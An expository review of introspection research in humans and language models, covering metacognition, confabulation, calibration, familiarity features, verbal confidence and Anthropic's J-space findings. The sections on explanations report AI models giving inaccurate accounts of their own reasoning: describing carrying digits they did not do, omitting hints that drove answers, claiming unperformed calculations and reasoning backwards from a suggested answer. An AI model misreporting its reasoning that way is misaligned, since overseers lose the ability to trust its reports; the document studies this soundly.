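But a child who noticed his own hand on his jaw and answered on that basis might agree with the parent even more often than one who answered from the pain. This is the same gap as in Sellars's story. In practice, a child probably answers from the pain, because it is hard to ignore and he cannot see his own face. It is less obvious that he would report a doubt or a passing intention from the state itself. Skinner accepts that the adults' inferences are sometimes wrong, and he thinks the limits of this kind of teaching explain why words for private events have never formed a stable vocabulary.

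### Learning to recognise uncertainty

In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another, and doubt is one of their main examples. Metacognition is the ability to represent, monitor and control one's own cognitive processes. They call it explicit when its results are conscious and held in working memory, where a person can usually report them, and implicit when it runs automatically. For example, skilled typists show implicit metacognition when they slow down slightly after hitting a wrong key, while being able to say "I made a mistake" is explicit. Different factors affect the two.

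According to Heyes and colleagues, learners need to do three things, the first of which is to tell metacognitive feelings, such as low confidence, apart from other feelings, such as fear. A coach helps by telling a nervous athlete that she is keyed up, not unprepared. Adults still sometimes confuse the two kinds of feeling. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face changed people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual task.

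Learners also have to interpret the feelings. People usually take the ease of reading a sentence as a sign that it is true. When experimenters made false statements easy to process and true ones difficult, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. Finally, learners need shared ways of expressing confidence, so that "sure" means, for instance, an 85% chance of being right rather than 75%. Groups making joint decisions about ambiguous images or sounds quickly develop such conventions, and groups that coordinate better are more accurate.

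The experiments on ease of reading show that teaching can change what a feeling means to someone, but not that it created the ability to notice the feeling, which the participants presumably already had. A training study provides more informative evidence. Participants who received feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task became better calibrated in a memory task too, so they had learned more than which answers earned approval in the first task. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) reports that people also detect sensory signals more accurately after discussing their perceptions with others, even without objective feedback.

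There is less evidence about early childhood. Heyes and colleagues predict that children will develop better metacognition if their parents often ask questions like "Are you sure?", but they base this on similar findings about how children learn to understand other people's minds. They also knew of no twin studies or cross-cultural comparisons of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy.

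### Explanations that people make up

Adults who have learned to report some of their states well are not reliable about everything in their minds. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often do not know what caused their own behaviour but readily explain it anyway. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

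In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which would make certain later answers more likely. Memorising "ocean-moon", for instance, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than had probably been influenced.

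Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people first saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had played no role.

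The most direct test of privileged access compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the file described the candidate as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers judged the candidate on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would influence such judgements. The correlations were as follows.

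| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same theories about what makes someone seem intelligent, likeable or flexible. The readers were right when the shared theory was right, but they showed no sign of knowing anything extra about themselves.

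This conclusion is disputed. The correlations compare group averages, so they could hide real self-knowledge if readers weighted the factors differently and each knew her own weights. A later reanalysis using different statistical tests found clear evidence of access. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and did not rule out the influence of what participants thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show people could never be accurate. Even so, a difference in knit or weave cannot explain why someone preferred one of several identical pairs of stockings.

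Nisbett and Wilson's claim is also narrower than many people think. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and that people know more about their own emotions and plans than observers do. A shopper may therefore correctly report that she prefers the last pair of stockings but be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that such errors persist partly because nobody corrects them. Someone who blames stress for his insomnia can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during a stressful week, he can say that he was exhausted.

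Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, extends the doubt from causes to attitudes, such as judgements and intentions. He argues that people know their own attitudes by mindreading, the ability they use to work out what others think. This interpretation feels like direct access because it is fast and unconscious. Carruthers accepts that people can introspect their perceptions and mental images, so they have more evidence about themselves than observers do, though they interpret it in a similar way.

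One of his examples is a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between his brain hemispheres. Experimenters showed the instruction "Walk!" only to the right hemisphere, and the patient got up. When asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had apparently registered the movement and supplied an intention to explain it.

On this view, Dick never stops applying Jones's theory to himself, but he becomes so quick at it that he no longer notices. The applause could not show whether he was interpreting himself or had access to his own states, since both methods can give the right answer. The split-brain case shows that interpretation can supply a report when access is missing, but people might have access in ordinary cases and interpret only when it fails. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, also considers it premature to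 conclude that people's knowledge of their own minds depends on mindreading. Even if someone interprets her inner speech, her report still depends on the thought she reports by an internal route if that thought caused the speech.

### Whose state corrects the report?

According to Sellars, Skinner, and Heyes and colleagues, other people correct a speaker's reports by checking them against the speaker's own condition. For example, a father looks at his daughter's knee before he agrees that it hurts. This correction is imperfect, but it helps connect her words to her pain. A language model is also corrected during pretraining when it predicts "my knee hurts", but the correction depends on the condition of the writer's knee.

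Skinner's blind man would be in the model's position if his teacher were naming the objects on a different tray in another room. He might learn which names tend to follow which, and even predict them well, but the corrections would not connect the names to what he was touching. The model can do better where its states happen to match those of the person who wrote the text, as with facts that are hard for both to recall. Developers can also later train it on true reports about itself.

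Parents correct children much less often than we would expect if correction were what turned learned words into introspective reports. Nobody checks most of a child's doubts and daydreams. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky objects more broadly that accounts which neglect the child's own contribution to learning a language attribute almost everything of interest to an unexplained step called generalisation. Children also learn by listening, as a model does. A girl who hears her brother say "it hurts" after a fall can use the words when she falls herself. But she can do this because her knee works much like his. The resemblance narrows down what the words could refer to, so a few corrections may be enough.

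Children also have states that guide their behaviour before they have words for them. Skinner's account relies on this, because a child must already hold his jaw before anyone can teach him to say "toothache". Heyes and colleagues cite research suggesting that infants ask for help when they do not know something, and treat this implicit metacognition as a basis for the explicit kind. Correction may therefore mostly teach children words for monitoring they already do. If so, the lack of correction in pretraining is a reason to doubt that a model's words depend on its states, but not a reason to doubt that it monitors those states. A model that already had a usable signal of its own ignorance might need only a few corrections to learn to report that ignorance.

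## Do models track their own confidence and knowledge without introspective talk?

A model could develop a signal of its own ignorance before it learns to say "I don't know". Researchers can look for this signal without asking the model to describe itself. They can compare the probabilities it gives its answers with how often those answers are right, or search its activations for patterns that separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

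### Calibration

A quiz player is calibrated if, of 100 answers she gives with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. If only 60 are right, she is overconfident. To test a language model's calibration, researchers group its answers by the probability it gave them, then compare each group's average probability with its share of correct answers.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

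Predicting text well can produce calibration because of how the loss works. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a set of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats.

If the model lowers the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.673 nats, the lowest that any single probability can achieve. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency. This works even if the text contains only questions and their answers, and nobody in it writes "I'm fairly sure".

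*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this question, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When multiple-choice options were labeled with letters, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of tasks. Calibration usually improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The models may have been good at comparing concrete options but worse at judging whether any of them was right.

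### Confidence in a meaning

Lettered options make calibration easy because the whole answer is a single token. Without them, a model asked for the capital of France might say "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence that the answer is Paris.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured models' confidence in the meaning of their answers. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence was 70%. In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated in this sense. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got far fewer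 answers right.

The explanation extends the loss calculation above. If a model is 70% confident in a meaning but right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of that meaning slightly less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would help. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model needs some indication, before its first word, of how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. They therefore expect calibration wherever a model can easily predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. They prove only weaker versions of these last two steps, so the full explanation is a conjecture.

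They tested the conjecture by training small add-on networks for the Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the spread of the model's own answers to school maths problems without working through them. Where this was easy to learn, the model tended to be well calibrated. The conjecture also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons in writing first, because it can't tell in advance what answer the reasoning will reach. On maths problems, base models that reasoned this way were miscalibrated. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than that accuracy would justify.

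Here the model has to predict its own tendency to say "Paris", whether or not Paris is correct. The theory is therefore an unusually direct argument that pretraining can reward a model for having information about itself. But the add-on experiment shows only that researchers can extract this information with a little training. The model may not have a separate state that represents it.

Post-training can distort these probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral 7B variants and found that the one trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base model or the one with only supervised fine-tuning. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. But the underlying information can survive post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning looked badly miscalibrated,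 but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Some individual neurons help adjust a model's confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which make a prediction more or less spread out while rarely changing which token ranks first. They found these neurons in the last layer of models from five families, with model sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

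Before a model turns its residual stream into a score for each token, it rescales the stream to a standard size. An entropy neuron writes to directions that have almost no effect on any token's score. GPT-2 Small has only about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions. The neuron's output still makes the whole stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and brings the scores closer together. If the two leading tokens are 2 points apart, the first gets 88% of the probability they share. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the first token is still ahead, but its share falls to 73%, so the model is less confident.

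Stolfo and colleagues studied these entropy neurons on text that repeats itself. A model can become almost certain that a repetition will continue, so its loss is very large if the repetition stops. The entropy neurons reduced this certainty. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each word, the pattern that models default to when they are very uncertain.

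These neurons show that pretraining produces mechanisms for regulating confidence, but a model can regulate its confidence without monitoring itself. A neuron that spreads out the prediction whenever text repeats may be responding only to the repetition. The neurons' position also makes them a poor basis for self-reports. Later tokens can draw on earlier activations only through attention, and these neurons are in the last layer, after the final attention step. A later report could depend on whatever activates the neurons, but not directly on their output.

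### Familiar names and invented answers

Signals about whether a model recognises a name appear in earlier layers, where later computation can use them. The post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* introduces Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question. When the prompt had no chat formatting and said that Michael Batkin "plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". A guess is reasonable when predicting text, because the name of a sport is likely to come next. When a user asked the Assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

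By default, the chat format activates a group of features, or patterns in the activations, that push the model towards saying it can't answer. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, and with the "can't answer" group suppressed, it says "Basketball".

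The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known" features while asking about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features while asking about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the account is probably incomplete.

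When the same circuit misfires, the model can confidently invent an answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, apparently enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers. It then made the most plausible guess it could, much as it does with Batkin without the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features, the model declined to answer.

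Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They examined the activations on the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. One pattern was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" pattern responded to "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

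These patterns came from the base model, before anyone had trained it to decline questions. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" pattern to the chat version of the smallest model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. The added pattern was about twice the normal size of the residual stream, so this result shows that the chat model responds to the pattern but not how much it normally relies on it. Refusals became much rarer when the researchers altered the chat model's weights so that nothing could write to the "unknown" direction, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

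Before fine-tuning, the signal probably helped with recall. Adding the "unknown" pattern made later parts of the network, including those that normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. Adding the "known" pattern had the opposite effect. A signal like this could also help a base model predict when a writer will hedge about an obscure fact.

The link between familiarity and refusal appears in newer models too. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-12B refused to discuss seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names its activations marked as less familiar. The familiarity signal separated the seven from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955, and shifting it towards "unfamiliar" steadily increased refusals. In a later layer, researchers could suppress refusals without changing familiarity, so familiarity and refusal are separate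 steps. Not every assistant refuses when a name is unfamiliar. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models rarely made up facts about people they did not recognise, while others never refused and always produced a confident biography.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Kadavath and colleagues tested a simple form of confidence rating by showing base models a question and one of their own answers, then asking whether the answer was true. Without examples of the task, the models usually gave "true" a probability near 50%. With 20 examples, their ratings became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing a model several of its other attempts at a short question also improved its ratings. For instance, if most attempts name Thomas Jefferson as the third president,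 an answer of "James Monroe" looks doubtful.

Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones, perhaps because smaller models make more obvious mistakes. The result doesn't suggest that a model is especially good at judging its own work. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from words someone else put in the prompt.

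Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced a confidence rating through Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. The model might have worked out its confidence only when it reached the request, or it might have formed an estimate straight after the answer and retrieved it later. At the line break, the model cannot yet see the request, so it must have formed any estimate found there without being asked.

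Adding a high- or low-confidence pattern at the line break changed the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same change at the end of the prompt had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35, and changes to the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. If the model had been unsure about the other question, its confidence in the present answer fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two confident answers did not lower confidence.

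Another experiment tested where the final step gets its information. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention to the line break changed up to 21%. The model apparently gathers information from the answer, stores an estimate at the line break and retrieves it to give a rating. Most of the evidence comes from one model, but the main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

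The stored estimate contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changes at the position just before the answer, where the model chooses its first token, did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing the answer. Neuroscientists call this a "second-order" account of confidence, meaning that confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of a decision. Such an account doesn't require one internal state to represent another, as Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

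Evaluating the answer is also not quite the same as evaluating the model's own thinking. The researchers supplied the answer as part of the prompt, which gives the same activations as when the model has just written it, so the estimate would have been identical if a person had typed the answer. The model could in principle compare the answer with its own prediction, which is still available at the position before the answer, but changes at that position made no difference. A report such as "I'm 80% sure that's right" can therefore depend on an internal estimate, but that estimate does little to support "I was guessing", which is a claim about how the answer came about.

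### When the words don't follow the signal

Stated confidence can also leave out information that exists elsewhere in the model. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average log probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.75. The gap is much wider in many small assistants. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, and that the spread of their token probabilities is a substantially better guide to which answers are right. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that activations encode stated confidence and the likelihood that an answer is right in perpendicular directions.

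The name signal has a similar problem. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" pattern to known names made "yes" less likely, and adding the "known" pattern to unknown names made it slightly more likely. The same patterns could switch refusals on and off much more easily.

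*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of the mismatch in both directions. A model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the question, it said it didn't know. On another question, it said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. These are only illustrations, but they show why a true "I don't know" in one format is weak evidence that a model can report its knowledge in general.

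### Recognising a name or checking a memory

The findings so far can be read in two ways. The more generous reading is that the familiarity signal and the stored confidence estimate are forms of self-monitoring that exist before the model learns to describe them. The familiarity signal varies with what the particular model can recall, and later computation uses it. On this reading, assistant training only has to connect the signal to phrases such as "I don't know".

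On the other reading, the network sorts names into familiar and unfamiliar without checking which facts it has stored about them. The Karpathy error supports this reading, since the "known" features responded to his name when the fact was missing. The order of processing also supports it. In Gemma 2 2B, the patterns that separate known from unknown names are at full strength by around layer 9, while two of the most important components that fetch facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20. These components run later, so the signal cannot depend on whether they succeed.

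This doesn't settle the matter, because recall begins before the model fetches the particular fact it needs. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work by Geva and colleagues showing that models load facts about a name onto its last token in early layers and pick out the relevant one later. The familiarity signal forms on that same token, so it could reflect how much the model has loaded about a person, which would be closer to checking a memory than to recognising a name. It would still be a poor guide to any particular fact, since a model may have loaded a great deal about Karpathy without loading the title of any of his papers.

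Singh and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Asher Koriat showing that people's apparent insight into their own memory can also come from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. A quiz player who buzzes in because a name sounds familiar, then finds that she has no answer, has made much the same mistake as Claude did with Karpathy. Relying on a cue therefore doesn't show that models lack something people have, but it does limit which reports the signal can support. A model that says "I don't recognise that name" because of the familiarity signal is reporting the state that caused the report, which satisfies the working definition of introspection. "I don't know which sport he plays" is a further claim, and the signal supports it only to the extent that familiarity and recall go together.

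The generous reading is stronger for the stored confidence estimate. The model forms this estimate without being asked, the estimate concerns a particular answer rather than a name, and it affects what the model later says about its confidence. Its main weakness as evidence of self-monitoring is that the model would form the same estimate for someone else's answer.

### Hard questions or missing knowledge

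A signal that predicts a model's mistakes may only measure how hard the questions are, which an outsider could also judge. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to estimate their own probability of knowing an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. After training, a model with 52 billion parameters could separate trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.864. Though trained only on trivia, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage.

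One experiment tested whether models' confidence reflects what they know or only how hard a question is. It compared two models, A and B, of the same size and design but with different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B). If the models had learned only how hard the questions were, each should have been no more confident on its own set than on the other's.

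| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's average estimate that it knows | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's average estimate that it knows | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, so the estimates contain some information about the individual model. But the differences are only about 6 percentage points, and even these might come from the training targets. An outsider could also learn from those targets that a model does well on geography and badly on opera.

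Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's results. When trained to predict which questions B could answer, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. When trained to predict which questions A could answer, both reached 0.863. Only the first result suggests that a model has access to information about itself that another model lacks.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations help predict if it will refuse or make up an answer when it lacks the right one. A classifier with access to late-layer activations beat the best prediction from the prompt by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 2.2 points, which was within the noise. In the first two models, then, the choice between refusing and making up an answer depended on something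 that the best prompt-based prediction missed. But late-layer activations may already encode the coming refusal, so the result doesn't show that the model first detected that it lacked the answer.

The same comparison can show that an apparent success is not evidence of introspection. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to judge which of two claims was stronger in their activations, such as their stored knowledge that the capital of France is Paris or a statement in the prompt that it is Rome. Llama 3 70B sorted cases into three levels of strength with an accuracy of 46% for the stored fact and 54% for the contrary claim. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them. The classifier reached 50% and 55%. The model may have had access to the strength of its beliefs, but it could have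 done this well without it.

Changing the prompt is less informative. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The increase was sensible, but anyone who could see the article would have raised their estimate too.

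A better test would keep the prompt the same and change what the model has learned. Researchers could invent a set of people and train three copies of a model. The first copy would read each name many times along with the person's sport, the second would read the names equally often in sentences unrelated to sport, and the third would never see them. Researchers would then ask all three, "Which sport does this person play?" A signal of question difficulty would be the same in every copy. A signal of familiarity with the name would be strong in the first two. Only a signal that depends on whether the model has learned the person's sport would be strong in the first copy and weak in the second.

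## When models explain their own thinking, do they describe what they did?

A model can state how confident it is in an answer and also explain how it reached it. Researchers can check the explanation if they know enough about the computation behind the answer. In the clearest case, Anthropic traced much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out a simple sum and also asked the model how it had got the answer.

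### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

The diagram for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

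When a user asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the wording of the question had not made Claude switch to the school method. Its explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the diagram has no step that carries a 1, and the model uses the rough estimate instead.

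This report is almost purely imitation. Human text contains many explanations of addition by carrying, so a model can learn to give one without drawing on how it actually adds. It learned to add through a different process, in which training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to this difference between learning to explain and learning to calculate.

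Some doubt remains because the researchers report only one such exchange. They did not change the addition features to see whether the explanation stayed the same, which would directly test whether the explanation depends on those features. Their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the computation, so it could have missed a mechanism for carrying digits. Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a method the user could follow.

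Human text often contains no true description of a model's method for the model to copy. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. People rarely work out the date of a citation this way, so a model that explained its prediction as a person would would probably say something false.

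### Explanations that omit the cause

Models also leave out influences on their answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to mention the position of the stockings. In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they almost never mentioned the pattern and instead defended the choice on other grounds.

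Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted option, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

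The design lets researchers identify a cause of the answer without looking inside the model. But an omission is weaker evidence against introspection than a false explanation. The model can read the hint in the prompt but may leave it out because people who write out their reasoning seldom admit to copying an answer. The models were also working towards an answer, and nobody had asked them what influenced it. Even an acknowledgement could come from rereading the prompt. "The professor chose B" only describes the text, and the model makes a causal claim about itself only when it says something like "I chose B because the professor did."

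Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether its written steps match its computation. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the two matched when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. Its features included one for the square root of 64, which was also a step in its written reasoning. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to choose its steps. If the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggests 4, the model can write that the cosine is 0.8. The written steps then appear in the opposite order from the one in which the model found them.

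### What the J-space is

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that models can report some of their states much more accurately. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched for activation patterns that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change in one layer's activations affects what the model will say next or later in the text.

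Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in it alters the final layer at the same position and at each later one, t′. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer's output into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging keeps patterns that promote a word such as "spider" across many contexts and filters out those that lead to it only for reasons peculiar to one sentence.

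Each token therefore has its own direction in the activations of each layer. The J-space consists of the patterns that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space's contents are meaningful only from just over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

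The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They compare the J-space to a global workspace partly because the model uses it for this kind of silent reasoning. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a small shared store that many brain systems can read.

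### Do Claude's reports match the J-space?

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that the swap would have made no difference if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere.

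Some effect of this kind is built into the method, because the J-lens selects directions that tend to make the model say particular words. So the researchers also derived a pattern for each concept without the lens, using the "Tell me about" method from concept injection. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps. They ran a similar test on two-step questions like the one about the spider. The table shows how often the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in the first test, and how often it made the matching answer the most likely one in the second.

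| What the researchers swapped | Naming a choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| J-lens directions for single words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the remainder contained about 93% of the variance of the concept patterns, but swapping it rarely changed the model's answer. This small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space. This is the main evidence that the model is less able to report representations outside the J-space.

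The sport test is better evidence that the J-space is linked to speech than that the model introspects. Like the stimulation in Lindsey's "love" example, the soccer pattern could supply the next word directly. The model might not even choose a sport until it has to name one, in which case it had no earlier thought to report. Experiments that inject a concept while the model is still reading the question avoid part of this problem.

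A test with line lengths shows that a question can make a state reportable. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model must track how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same swap did not move the line break when the model continued the passage. The results were similar across 11 passages.

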